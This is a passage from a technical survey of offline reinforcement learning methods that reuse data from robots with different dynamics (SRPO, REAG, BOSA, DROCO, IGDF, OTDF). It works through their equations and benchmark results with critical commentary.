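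The weight $\eta$ matters as well. On hopper's medium-expert data with altered mass, changing it had these effects:

| $\eta$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 53.6 | 65.3 | 99.7 | 60.5 | 75.9 |
| BCQ | 75.4 | 70.4 | 84.2 | 67.9 | 61.9 |

Halving or doubling $\eta$ removes most of CQL's gain and makes BCQ perform worse than it does with plain mixing. Using $\eta = 0.1$ for every simulated task is better practice than tuning each one separately, and 0.1 was the best or joint-best value in 16 of 24 hopper comparisons, though the quadruped needed 0.01.

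### Rewarding familiar good states

SRPO (state regularized policy optimization) changes rewards without comparing transitions. In *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) start from the observation that good policies often visit similar states even when they need different actions to reach them. For example, they trained two policies to balance a pendulum, each under a different strength of gravity. Both kept it nearly upright and moving slowly, but with different torques.

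SRPO therefore encourages the policy to visit states that good policies visit under other dynamics. If $\zeta(s)$ is the distribution of those states and $d^\pi(s)$ is the policy's own, the new reward is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \lambda\ln\frac{\zeta(s)}{d^\pi(s)}$$

A classifier $D(s)$ estimates the ratio as $D/(1-D)$. To train it, SRPO ranks a batch of states by estimated value and labels the top 20% as good, or the top 50% for medium-expert data. If $D = 0.8$, the ratio is 4, and with $\lambda = 0.1$ the reward rises by 0.14. (The printed algorithm adds the ratio itself instead of its logarithm.)

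SRPO's theory assumes that if one environment allows a move from one state to another in a single step, the others do too, perhaps with a different action. Pendulums of different lengths satisfy this assumption, but the ditch example does not. The far side of the ditch has a high value in the source data, so SRPO would probably label it a good state and raise the rewards there, which would make the jump look even better. *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies this weakness and proposes imitating only the expert states that remain accessible under all the dynamics.

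### Policies that take a desired return as input

A decision transformer is a sequence model that learns to predict the logged action from the preceding history and the return that followed, so it has no Bellman backup to correct. At test time, the user specifies a high return and the model chooses actions that came before such returns in the data. Return labels from the source data can be wrong for the target environment. If a long stride led to a return of 90 in the old logs but leads to 40 on the worn robot, a request for 90 will produce the stride and a return of 40.

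Wang and colleagues explain why DARA's correction is not enough for a decision transformer. The correction is derived for a single optimal policy, but a decision transformer contains a family of policies, one for each requested return, and its labels need to be right for all of them. DARA's penalties also measure how much likelier a transition is in the source than in the target, not how much return it would lose in the target. Ten penalties of 1 would lower the stride's label from 90 to 80, which is still twice what the worn robot can earn.

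Their method, REAG (return augmentation), relabels the source returns to match the distribution of target returns. In theory, a source return at the 80th percentile for a given state and action should become the 80th-percentile target return. This makes the two datasets agree for every requested return if the same behaviour policy collected both. Those distributions are hard to estimate, so the practical version treats them as bell curves with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$:

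$$\psi(g) = \mu_{\text{tar}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{tar}}}{\sigma_{\text{src}}}\,(g-\mu_{\text{src}})$$

Suppose source returns after the stride have a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and target returns have a mean of 45 and a standard deviation of 9. A source return of 90 is one standard deviation above the source mean, so its new label is 54, which is one standard deviation above the target mean.

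The means come from two CQL critics, one for each dataset. The standard deviations measure how much each critic's estimates vary between actions in a state, although the theory requires the variation in returns after one action. Wang and colleagues also limit the ratio of the standard deviations, for example to between 0.9 and 1 for hopper. With a ratio this close to 1, the relabelling mostly adds the difference between the two critics' estimates to the reward, and one of those critics learns only from the small target dataset.

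Three kinds of decision transformer were tested on 18 tasks each. Relabelling improved on plain mixing in 42 of the 54 comparisons, by 1.7 points on average. Summing DARA's corrected rewards improved on plain mixing in 33, by 1.1 points on average. On hopper, QT, the strongest of the three models, still did worse with relabelled mass-shifted source data than with target data alone. It scored 51.8, 76.3 and 74.0 on medium, medium-replay and medium-expert data, compared with 70.9, 83.4 and 108.2 without the source data.

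## How can the critic be made cautious about transitions as well as actions?

DARA leaves false transitions in the critic's training data. *Beyond OOD State Actions*, by Liu and colleagues, introduces BOSA, a method that removes them. BOSA uses one support constraint to limit the actor to actions that are plausible under the mixed data, and another to ensure that the critic learns only from transitions that are plausible in the target.

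### BOSA's two constraints

The actor's constraint is SPOT's minimum density, except that BOSA estimates the behaviour policy $\hat\pi_{\text{mix}}$ from the source and target data together and averages the log-density over states:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{mix}},\,a\sim\pi(\cdot|s)}\big[Q(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{mix}}}\big[\log\hat\pi_{\text{mix}}(\pi(s)|s)\big] > \epsilon_\pi$$

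The policy can therefore still take an implausible action in a few states if it takes common ones elsewhere.

Neural networks are hard to train under a strict constraint, so BOSA uses a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\log\hat\pi_{\text{mix}}(\pi(s)|s)\big]-\epsilon_\pi\Big)$$

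While the policy violates the constraint, the bracket is negative, so the minimisation increases $\lambda$, and the larger $\lambda$ moves the policy back towards the data. Once the policy satisfies the constraint, $\lambda$ falls towards zero and the actor's updates mainly maximise value.

The critic's constraint needs a model of the target dynamics, $\hat P_{\text{tar}}$, which BOSA fits to the target data alone. The critic then minimises

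$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_{\text{mix}},\,a'\sim\pi}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big\{\hat P_{\text{tar}}(s'|s,a)>\epsilon_P\big\}\big(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)^2\Big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is the usual squared error, multiplied by 1 if the recorded next state is likely enough under the target model and by 0 otherwise. In the ditch example, a good target model would give the far side a probability near zero, so all nine source jumps would drop out of this term and the critic would learn the jump's true value of 0.

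The second term lowers the critic's values for the states and actions in the source data. This matters most when the filter has rejected every transition for some source action, because the squared error then no longer constrains that action's value. Without the second term, the network could extrapolate to an arbitrarily high value. The paper lists small settings for the weight $w$ (0.01 and 0.1), as well as 0, which switches the term off.

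BOSA estimates both densities with conditional variational autoencoders. Such a network learns to compress an example $y$ into a short random code $z$ and to reconstruct it, given some context $x$. For the behaviour policy, $x$ is the state and $y$ the action. For the dynamics, $x$ is the state and action together, and $y$ is the next state. To estimate how likely $y$ is, BOSA draws $L$ codes from the encoder $q$ and averages:

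$$p(y|x) \approx \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{p(y|x,z_l)\,p(z_l|x)}{q(z_l|x,y)}, \qquad z_l\sim q(\cdot|x,y)$$

The encoder favours codes that suit $y$, and dividing by $q$ corrects for this.

A single dynamics model may assign a high density to an implausible transition, so BOSA trains five models and uses their lowest estimate. Suppose the five density estimates for a recorded stride are 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.19 and 0.04. Their average is 0.20, but a filter with a threshold of 0.1 rejects the stride because the lowest estimate is 0.04. Liu and colleagues found little benefit from using more than five models. The models are most likely to disagree where target data are scarce, so this caution may exclude source data where the learner most needs them.

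### What BOSA gained

Liu and colleagues tested BOSA on the same nine datasets as plain mixing, with 10% of the target data and either mass-shifted or joint-noise source data. BOSA scored higher than BCQ, CQL, MOPO and SPOT, trained with or without source data, on 14 of the 18 tasks. SPOT is the natural comparison because BOSA's code builds on it, and BOSA beat SPOT trained on target data alone on all 18 tasks.

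The paper's headline figure is that BOSA reached 74.4% of the best full-data performance with a tenth of the target data. That compares it with the strongest of the four algorithms on each task. The totals over nine tasks show more directly what the source data added:

| Source data | SPOT, target only | SPOT, mixed | BOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mass | 414.6 | 351.4 | 564.3 |
| Joint noise | 414.6 | 369.5 | 577.9 |

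With BOSA, mixing in source data raised scores by about 17 points per task instead of lowering them. But the experiments did not include IQL, which scored a total of 530.6 on the same nine tasks when Wen and colleagues trained it on target data alone. BOSA beat that result by only about 4 points per task with altered mass and 5 with joint noise.

The comparison with DARA covers the 12 hopper and walker2d tasks and uses DARA's best result with BCQ, CQL or MOPO on each task, which favours DARA. BOSA scored higher on nine of them. Its total was 415.3 to DARA's 383.2 with altered mass, but only 417.6 to 413.1 with joint noise. The paper also says that BOSA matched or beat two other baselines on all 12 tasks, but its own table contradicts this. With joint noise, the baseline that trains on source data and then fine-tunes on target data scored 107.3 on hopper's medium-expert data and 104.0 on walker2d's,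 compared with BOSA's 96.4 and 85.8. The other baseline, MABE, which learns a behaviour policy across both environments, beat BOSA on two hopper datasets with joint noise.

Liu and colleagues also varied both density thresholds and the share of target data, the latter from 5% to 50%. More target data generally helped, and BOSA outperformed SPOT across that range. In a simulation of the A1 robot with two million source transitions and 30,000 target transitions, BOSA outperformed SPOT, DARA and behaviour cloning.

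### Which part does the work?

Liu and colleagues tested BOSA by removing one part at a time. Performance fell most when they removed the actor's constraint, so they conclude that unfamiliar actions are still the dominant problem even when the data come from two environments. Removing the transition filter reduced performance by around 20%.

The paper's next sentence lists the actor's constraint again, this time among the parts whose removal did less damage. That sentence should almost certainly list the term that lowers source values instead, because removing that term is the only one of the appendix's four ablations that the discussion never mentions.

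In the fourth ablation, the critic trained only on target transitions, while the actor still trained on states from both datasets and stayed near the mixed behaviour policy. This hurt performance less than removing the filter and training the critic on all source transitions, although training became unstable and results varied widely across tasks. Some of BOSA's gain from the source data probably comes through the actor, which learns plausible behaviour in more states.

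The filter succeeded most clearly on the copied target data with model-generated next states, which had ruined SPOT's policies. On the three hopper datasets, where SPOT fell to 0.7 or less, BOSA scored 66.6, 14.2 and 70.7, slightly above SPOT's target-only scores. On walker2d its gains ranged from 0.8 to 11.3 points. Since the copies added no coverage, a filter that rejected nearly all of them would produce much the same result. The test therefore shows that BOSA can tolerate bad transitions, but provides little evidence about whether it can pick out useful ones.

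With the noisy copies, BOSA beat SPOT's target-only score on four of six datasets, by up to 14.1 points. It matched that score on walker2d's medium-expert data and fell 6 points short on medium-replay.

### A filter fitted to scarce data

BOSA needs a dynamics model because target data are scarce, but that scarcity also makes the model unreliable. If the afternoon's logs contain no long strides, the model has to extrapolate to predict where one would land. BOSA may then accept a stride that the worn hip can't make, or reject one that the hip can make.

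Lyu and colleagues tested BOSA with about 5,000 target transitions. Over 36 combinations of source and target datasets with altered limbs, its total score was 646.3, compared with 798.0 for IQL trained on the source and target data combined. With altered gravity, the totals were 763.2 and 825.0. The team suggests that BOSA scored lower because 5,000 transitions are too few to learn the dynamics, and because its actor is constrained by a mixed behaviour policy that mostly reflects the source. With a million source transitions, the target would supply only 0.5% of the data that determine which actions count as plausible.

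The average hides large differences. On the ant with altered limbs, with medium source data and expert target data, BOSA scored 72.2 and plain mixing 36.2. On the hopper with altered limbs and medium-replay source data, BOSA never scored above 1.3, while mixing scored about 10 or more. BOSA runs on TD3 and plain mixing on IQL, so part of the gap may come from the base algorithms.

*Target-Aligned Bellman Backup for Cross-domain Offline Reinforcement Learning* weights source transitions by their effect on the backup, but its guarantee also assumes an accurate predictor of the target. Other filters compare transitions without a dynamics model.

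### Planning for dynamics that change again

We have so far treated the target environment's dynamics as fixed, but the warehouse robot's hips will keep wearing after the engineers install the new policy. A policy that depends on the hips' exact current range of motion may soon fail.

Robust reinforcement learning prepares for this by choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible dynamics:

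$$\max_\pi\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J(\pi;P)$$

Suppose one gait would earn 90 now and 20 after further wear, while another would earn 70 and 60. Ordinary training selects the first gait because it earns more now, while robust training selects the second because its worst case is better. In *RobustRLlib*, a library and benchmark of robust methods, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) trace this worst-case objective to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

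The same idea works inside a Bellman backup, where the critic assumes the worst allowed distribution of next states:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{robust}}Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\inf_{P\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P}\Big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

A distributionally robust backup lowers an action's value when a nearby outcome would be worse, whereas CQL lowers it when the action is rare in the data. Under the robust backup, a long stride that ends close to a fall loses a lot of value even if it appears often in the data.

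In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao and colleagues first checked whether existing methods have this problem. They used IGDF, a transition filter, to train a policy for the standard hopper on expert data from that robot and from a hopper with restricted joints. They then restricted the test robot's joints. The policy trained with the full target dataset lost 40.9% of its performance at the medium level of restriction and 72.4% at the hard level. A policy trained with a tenth of the target data lost more at every level. Under a mild change in limb size, it lost 66.9%, compared with 21.8% for the policy trained with the full dataset.

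This is good evidence that scarce target data make a policy fragile. It doesn't show that the source data contributed, because the experiment didn't include a policy trained only on target data.

### DROCO's two kinds of backup

Qiao and colleagues propose DROCO (dual-robust cross-domain offline RL), which treats the two datasets differently. Target transitions receive an ordinary backup, and source transitions receive a worst-case one:

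$$\mathcal{T}Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{tar}}}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big] & \text{for target data}\\[4pt] r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_{\text{src}}}\Big[\inf_{\bar s:\,d(s',\bar s)\le\epsilon}\ \max_{a'}Q(\bar s,a')\Big] & \text{for source data}\end{cases}$$

Both maxima cover only actions that the behaviour policy might take, which guards against unfamiliar actions, as in IQL. For a source transition, the critic uses the lowest value among all states within a distance $\epsilon$ of the recorded next state. It does not do this for target transitions, because they are too few to add much robustness and the extra caution would lower performance in the target environment as it is now.

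Taking the worst case over a circle around each source outcome serves two purposes. If the circle is wide enough to include the true target outcome, the worst-case value can't exceed the true value, so the critic doesn't overestimate. Any remaining width allows for changes in the target. Suppose a source stride lands 3 cm from where the worn robot would land, and $\epsilon$ is 5 cm. The circle then also covers a further shift of up to 2 cm in the robot's landing point, in any direction. For the same $\epsilon$, a larger gap between source and target leaves a smaller margin.

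The formal guarantees follow this picture. In a table of values, repeated backups converge to a single answer. If the circles always include every possible target outcome, and $K$ limits how fast the critic's values change with distance, then for every source state and action

$$Q^*(s,a) - \frac{2\gamma\epsilon K}{1-\gamma} \ \le\ \hat Q(s,a)\ \le\ Q^*(s,a)$$

where $Q^*$ is the value of the best target policy that stays within the data's actions. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is $198\,\epsilon K$. If moving the next state by $\epsilon$ changes its value by at most 0.1, the estimate can be up to 19.8 too low, but never too high. A second guarantee says that the policy will earn at least its estimated value after any further change that fits inside the remaining margin.

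The paper measures the size of such a change by the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. This suits robots better than total variation, because a small shift counts as small. But a 1% chance of ending up 100 cm away gives the same average as a shift of 1 cm every time, and a search within 1 cm of the recorded outcome covers only the second. The paper treats the worst case within Wasserstein distance $\epsilon$ as equivalent to the worst case within $\epsilon$ of the recorded outcome, but this holds only if no single outcome may move further than $\epsilon$. The guarantee therefore covers small, steady changes, such as a stiffening joint, but not rare, large ones, such as a fall.

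### From circles to predicted states

A fixed circle is impractical when source and target differ a lot. In the ditch example, it would have to stretch from the far side to the bottom of the ditch, so the critic would treat every safe source landing near a ditch as a possible fall. *Robust Transfer Learning with Side Information* (2026) describes the same problem for uncertainty sets centred on a distant source. It recommends centring them on an estimate of the target dynamics instead, because a smaller radius is then enough.

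DROCO does something similar. It trains seven dynamics models on the target data, asks each where a source action would lead, and takes the lowest value among the seven predictions. The backup for a source transition subtracts a penalty:

$$y = r + \gamma\big[V(s')-\beta u\big], \qquad u = V(s') - \min_i V(\hat s'_i)$$

Here $\hat s'_i$ is model $i$'s prediction of the next state, and $V$ is the state value that IQL learns. At $\beta=1$ the recorded next state cancels out, so the source record supplies only a state, an action and a reward. At $\beta=0.1$ the recorded next state keeps 90% of the weight.

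Suppose the models correctly predict that a jump ends in the ditch. If every record counts equally, the critic's value for jumping is then $8.1(1-\beta)$. The safe step, worth 1, has the higher value only when $\beta$ exceeds about 0.88. Qiao and colleagues used $\beta=0.1$ on 16 of their 32 tasks and at least 1 on only seven, so for most tasks the algorithm is considerably less cautious than the theory.

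The penalty can also be negative. If the jump fails in the source but the models predict success in the target, $u=-10$ and the backup raises the jump's value. Even at $\beta=0.1$, jumping is worth 1.71, and the policy correctly jumps. The source data undervalue the jump, and DARA's penalties would have lowered its value further.

Everything again depends on models fitted to scarce target data. The paper limits the overestimation that their errors can cause, provided each prediction is within a total variation distance of $\delta_P<\tfrac12$ from the truth:

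$$\text{overestimation} \le \big(1-(1-2\delta_P)^7\big)\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

For $\delta_P=0.01$, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, this is about 13. But the standard robots don't meet the condition, because their next states are deterministic while the models predict Gaussian distributions, and the total variation distance between a Gaussian and a single point is always 1. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that small prediction errors are hard to achieve with little data.

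They add one more safeguard for this reason. On source data the critic uses the Huber loss, which squares an error $e$ only up to a threshold $\delta$ and grows linearly beyond it:

$$\ell_\delta(e) = \begin{cases}\tfrac12e^2 & |e|<\delta\\ \delta\big(|e|-\tfrac12\delta\big) & |e|\ge\delta\end{cases}$$

A wildly wrong source value then pulls on the critic with limited force.

### DROCO's scores before and after a change

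Qiao and colleagues used the standard halfcheetah, hopper, walker2d and ant as targets, with 10% of each D4RL dataset. The source robots had nearly immobile joints or altered limbs. These are the total scores over 16 tasks for each kind of source, with no change at deployment:

| Method | Restricted joints | Altered limbs |
|---|---|---|
| DROCO | 1105.2 | 1166.4 |
| OTDF | 969.8 | 1025.1 |
| IGDF | 964.3 | 1012.7 |
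| IQL, plain mixing | 925.4 | 981.6 |
| DARA | 923.0 | 981.1 |
| CQL, plain mixing | 789.9 | 802.7 |
| BOSA | 774.5 | 702.9 |

Lyu and colleagues propose the OTDF filter. DROCO beats plain IQL mixing by about 11 points per task. BOSA came last in both columns even with this larger amount of target data, although it scored 84.3 on halfcheetah's expert data with restricted joints, more than any other method.

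The table omits target-only training, so DROCO's lead over plain mixing is no evidence that it would beat training on the target data alone. On the nine medium, medium-replay and medium-expert tasks for halfcheetah, hopper and walker2d, DROCO's scores add up to 466.0 with restricted joints and 488.5 with altered limbs, both below the 530.6 that Wen and colleagues report for IQL trained on a tenth of the target data and no source data. This doesn't prove that DROCO would lose to target-only training, because the two experiments may have used different tenths of the data and their implementations differ.

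The results under perturbation are stronger. The table below shows policies trained on halfcheetah's expert data with restricted joints in the source. Apart from DROCO's 54.4, the scores after a change follow from the percentage losses that the paper reports:

| Change at deployment | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Joints, easy level | 54.4 | below 40 | below 24 |
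| Limbs, easy level | 39 | 30 | 10 |
| Adversarial, largest scale | 42 | 21 | 8 |

The adversarial test replaces each next state with the nearby state to which the critic assigns the lowest value. OTDF scored 12 points higher than DROCO without these changes, but lower under every one of them. On walker2d's expert data, the strongest adversarial change reduced DROCO's score by 23.4%, OTDF's by 55.9% and IGDF's by 75.3%.

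DROCO performed better with restricted joints than with altered limbs. Qiao and colleagues attribute this to the source data, which came from a robot with restricted joints and no altered limbs. An engineer could therefore choose a source that resembles the wear they expect. The comparison covers only two filters, neither designed for robustness, so it doesn't show how DROCO compares with a robust method trained on the target data.

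Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust algorithms under 273 perturbation settings, though not with paired source and target datasets. Robust methods outperformed standard ones on average, but both got much worse as the perturbations grew, and the robust methods' advantage was smaller offline than online. The kind of perturbation a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

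### The price of caution

When Qiao and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 1 for every task, DROCO became slightly more robust but generally scored lower in the unchanged target environment. With $\beta$ at 1.2, the critic tended to undervalue actions, and performance fell further on the tasks they examined. Replacing the Huber loss with squared error made the policy less robust to every kind of change they tried, so some of DROCO's robustness comes from the Huber loss, which the guarantees don't cover.

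The number of dynamics models had little effect on scores, which averaged between 73.2 and 74.7 over eight datasets with three, five, seven or nine models. Training took 7 hours 26 minutes, compared with 5 hours 24 minutes for plain IQL, and the models accounted for most of the extra time.

Choosing $\beta$ and $\delta$ is a bigger practical difficulty. The best values differ between tasks, and the reported scores use separate values for each dataset. Qiao and colleagues suggest starting with $\beta$ at or below 1 and $\delta$ at 30 or 50. The warehouse engineers could start there, but to refine $\beta$ they would need to know how much further the hips will wear. They would also have no simulator of the worn robot for comparing results.

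## How can a method tell which source transitions to keep?

A filter only has to rank the recorded source transitions by how well each one fits the target data. BOSA's filter predicts which state the target robot would reach, but a filter can rank transitions without that prediction.

### IGDF: does this next state fit this action?

Wen and colleagues introduced IGDF (info-gap data filtering) in *Contrastive Representation for Data Filtering in Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning*. It learns to pick one right answer out of many wrong ones. IGDF takes a state and action from the target data. The right answer, or positive sample, is the next state that the target log records after them. The negative samples are next states drawn at random from the source data. If $h$ is the score and there are $K-1$ negatives, training minimises the contrastive loss

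$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{h(s,a,s'_{\text{tar}})}{h(s,a,s'_{\text{tar}})+\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}h(s,a,s'_k)}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance of choosing the true next state by guessing in proportion to the scores.

Two networks, called encoders, produce the score. One turns the state and action into a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of 16 or 64 numbers, and the other turns the next state into a vector $\psi(s')$ of the same size. IGDF scales both to length 1 and sets

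$$h(s,a,s') = \exp\big(\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')\big)$$

so every score lies between 0.37 and 2.72. The encoders train for 7,000 steps before policy learning begins, and IGDF uses them only for filtering.

During policy learning, IGDF ranks each batch of source transitions by score and keeps the top 25% or 75%, depending on the task. It draws enough source transitions for the ones it keeps to fill half of the training batch. At 25%, for example, it draws 512 source transitions, keeps 128, and adds 128 target transitions. It multiplies the critic's squared error on each kept source transition by $h$, so the best-fitting transition can count up to seven times as much as the worst-fitting one. The published algorithm, which runs on IQL, applies this filtering and weighting only to the $Q$ update, and trains the state value $V$ and the actor on the unfiltered mixture.

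### Is the information gap really bounded?

DARA's log ratio becomes infinite when the target can't produce a source transition. Wen and colleagues replace it with a difference in mutual information, which measures how much the state and action reveal about the next state. If $\rho(s')$ is the overall frequency of a next state, the mutual information is the average of $\ln[P(s'|s,a)/\rho(s')]$. IGDF's gap $\Delta I$ is the target's version minus the source's, and on source data it equals

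$$\Delta I = D_{\text{KL}}(\rho_{\text{src}}\,\|\,\rho_{\text{tar}}) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{src}}\,\|\,P_{\text{tar}})$$

The last term is the average of DARA's log ratio. The argument is that the other term offsets it, because a next state that the target never produces from this action is probably rare in the target data altogether. Mutual information also can't exceed the entropy $H$ of the next states, a measure of how varied they are. From this the paper derives

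$$-H(\rho_{\text{src}}) \le \Delta I \le H(\rho_{\text{tar}})$$

The lower limit depends on the target's term never being negative. A true mutual information is never negative, but this term is averaged over source transitions, so it can be minus infinity. For example, the target robot may be unable to jump the ditch but often reach the far side by a bridge. The jump then has a log ratio of minus infinity, and nothing offsets it because the far side is common in the target data.

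IGDF scales the vectors to length 1, which keeps the practical score bounded but limits how sharply it can separate transitions. With 127 negatives, even perfect encoders would give the true next state a probability of only $e/(e+127/e)$, or about 5.5%.

Pairing target actions with unrelated source next states also loses information. With unlimited data and no cap on the score, the loss is lowest when $h$ is proportional to $P_{\text{tar}}(s'|s,a)/\rho_{\text{src}}(s')$. The source dynamics $P_{\text{src}}(s'|s,a)$ do not appear in this ratio because the negative samples are not real source transitions. The encoders can reject most negative samples by learning that a robot's next posture resembles its current one.

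Suppose a stride moves a robot's leg 40 cm before the leg wears and 20 cm afterward. Both outcomes look much more like the result of a stride than a random posture does, so both may score well. The outcome from the same state and action before the wear would be a far more informative negative example, but two datasets of continuous states almost never share a state and action.

The theory also assumes that the same behaviour policy collected both datasets. Wen and colleagues accept that very different policies would bias the estimate, but argue that such source data would be of little use. In tests with restricted joints and altered limbs, where the source data came from many different policies, IGDF still beat plain mixing, DARA and SRPO on 17 of 18 tasks.

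### What the ablations say about IGDF

The ranking is useful despite the easy negatives. Performance fell sharply when Wen and colleagues kept all the source data. It was better with 25% of the data on halfcheetah and hopper, and with 75% on walker2d.

Removing the weight $h$ while keeping the filter lowered the nine-task total from 634.7 to 621.3 with altered mass, and from 644.0 to 613.0 with joint noise. About half of the joint-noise drop came from hopper's medium-replay data, where scores varied by more than 20 points across seeds. The unweighted version did better on four of the 18 tasks, and the paper's main results report its scores for those tasks.

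Wen and colleagues also compared filtering directly with changing rewards. Instead of filtering, they added the inner product $\phi^\top\psi$ to the source rewards at three different strengths. The totals were 586 to 604 with altered mass and 584 to 607 with joint noise, all six lower than the weighted filter's. Since both versions used the same encoders, this is fairly good evidence that leaving out a doubtful transition is better than adjusting its reward. It fits the ditch example, where a penalty left the false landing place in the backup.

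### OTDF: matching the two datasets

The encoders must still learn from the target data and can overfit when it contains only five episodes. OTDF (optimal transport data filtering), by Lyu and colleagues, compares transitions without training a network to do so.

The Wasserstein distance in DROCO's guarantees comes from optimal transport, which finds how to turn one distribution into another while moving probability mass as little as possible. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that this distance, unlike a KL divergence, remains informative even when the two distributions don't overlap.

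OTDF joins each transition's state, action and next state into one vector, $u_i$ for the source and $u'_j$ for the target. Every source vector carries an equal share of the source's total mass of 1, and every target vector must receive an equal share. The plan $\mu_{ij}$ says how much mass goes from $u_i$ to $u'_j$, at a cost of $C(u_i,u'_j)$ per unit:

$$\min_{\mu\ge0}\ \sum_{i,j} C(u_i,u'_j)\,\mu_{ij} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_j\mu_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_{\text{src}}},\quad \sum_i\mu_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_{\text{tar}}}$$

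A source transition's score is minus its share of the total cost under the best plan $\mu^*$:

$$d_i = -\sum_j C(u_i,u'_j)\,\mu^*_{ij}$$

A score near zero means that the transition lies close to the target data it was matched with.

The critic uses only the best 80% of each source batch and weights each transition's squared error by $\exp(\hat d_i)$. Here $\hat d_i$ is the score rescaled within the batch so that the best transition gets 0 and the worst gets −1. The weights therefore lie between 0.37 and 1, however good or bad the batch is as a whole. If 30% of the source transitions are false, even a perfect ranking leaves a third of them in the best 80%.

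Lyu and colleagues use cosine distance as the cost and solve a slightly smoothed version of the problem with Sinkhorn's algorithm, a fast approximate method. Matching a million source transitions to about 5,000 target transitions takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor, and OTDF does this once, before training.

The choice of distance now does the work that a network would otherwise do. A distance between whole transitions also can't tell an unfamiliar situation from a false outcome. Suppose a target transition starts at position 0, uses command 1 and ends at 0.5. A source transition that starts at 0, uses command 1 and ends at 1 is false for the target, but its squared distance from the target transition is only 0.25. Another source transition starts at 5, uses command 0 and stays at 5. It is correct in both environments, but its squared distance is 46.25. A filter based on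 this distance would rather keep the false transition. (Cosine distance has a further quirk: it ignores length, so doubling every number in a transition costs nothing.)

### The return bound and the actor's constraint

Lyu and colleagues motivate the design with a bound on how much worse a policy can do in the target than in the environment described by the source dataset:

$$J_{\text{tar}}(\pi)-\hat J_{\text{src}}(\pi)\ \ge\ -C_1\Big(\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_{\text{src}},\pi)]}_{\text{source policy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_{\text{tar}},\pi)]}_{\text{target policy}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{TV}}(P_{\text{tar}},\hat P_{\text{src}})]}_{\text{dynamics}}\Big)-\text{constant}$$

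Here $\pi_{\text{src}}$ and $\pi_{\text{tar}}$ are the behaviour policies, and $C_1 = 2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$. The constant depends on how much the two behaviour policies differ. The filter is meant to reduce the dynamics term. Training the actor on source data keeps the source-policy term small, because IQL's actor imitates logged actions.

For the target-policy term, OTDF adds a penalty to the actor's loss $\mathcal{L}_\pi$:

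$$\mathcal{L}_\pi-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{src}}\cup\mathcal{D}_{\text{tar}}}\big[\ln\hat\pi_{\text{tar}}(\pi(s)|s)\big]$$

A generative model fitted to the target data produces ten actions for each state, and the actor's penalty is smaller if its action is close to any of them. BOSA instead bases its constraint on the mixed data.

If the behaviour policies choose different actions, a policy can't match both, so reducing one of the two policy terms tends to increase the other. This bound, like the standard bound on returns, is too loose to serve as a guarantee.

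A separate theorem relates the transport score to the total variation distance between the datasets, but it gives little support to the filter. It shows that similar datasets have low transport costs, but the filter depends on low-cost transitions having similar dynamics. If no transition appears in both datasets, the total variation distance is 1 and the theorem implies only that the cost can't exceed its maximum.

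### OTDF's results with five target episodes

Lyu and colleagues tested three changes to the target robot: halved gravity, restricted joints and altered limbs. For each change they combined four robots, three grades of source data and three grades of target data, which gives 36 tasks. The target dataset always held five episodes. These are the total scores:

| Method | Gravity | Altered limbs | Restricted joints |
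|---|---|---|---|
| OTDF | 1160.7 | 1274.3 | 1547.6 |
| IGDF | 803.6 | 808.7 | 1271.0 |
| DARA | 851.0 | 816.8 | 1219.8 |
| SRPO | 825.5 | 803.1 | 1195.7 |
| IQL, plain mixing | 825.0 | 798.0 | 1193.0 |
| BOSA | 763.2 | 646.3 | 513.5 |

OTDF beat plain mixing by 9 to 13 points per task. IGDF, DARA and SRPO all stayed within about 2 points of it.

The gain was very uneven across robots. Each cell below adds up nine tasks, with plain mixing first and OTDF after it:

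| Robot | Gravity | Altered limbs | Restricted joints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 301.2 → 251.4 | 195.0 → 254.3 | 104.3 → 158.5 |
| Hopper | 133.4 → 276.2 | 113.1 → 86.8 | 471.2 → 422.7 |
| Walker2d | 276.2 → 365.6 | 162.9 → 398.9 | 240.1 → 400.8 |
| Ant | 114.2 → 267.5 | 327.0 → 534.3 | 377.4 → 565.6 |

Walker2d and ant accounted for 89% of the total gain. OTDF did worse than plain mixing on halfcheetah with altered gravity and on hopper with altered limbs or restricted joints.

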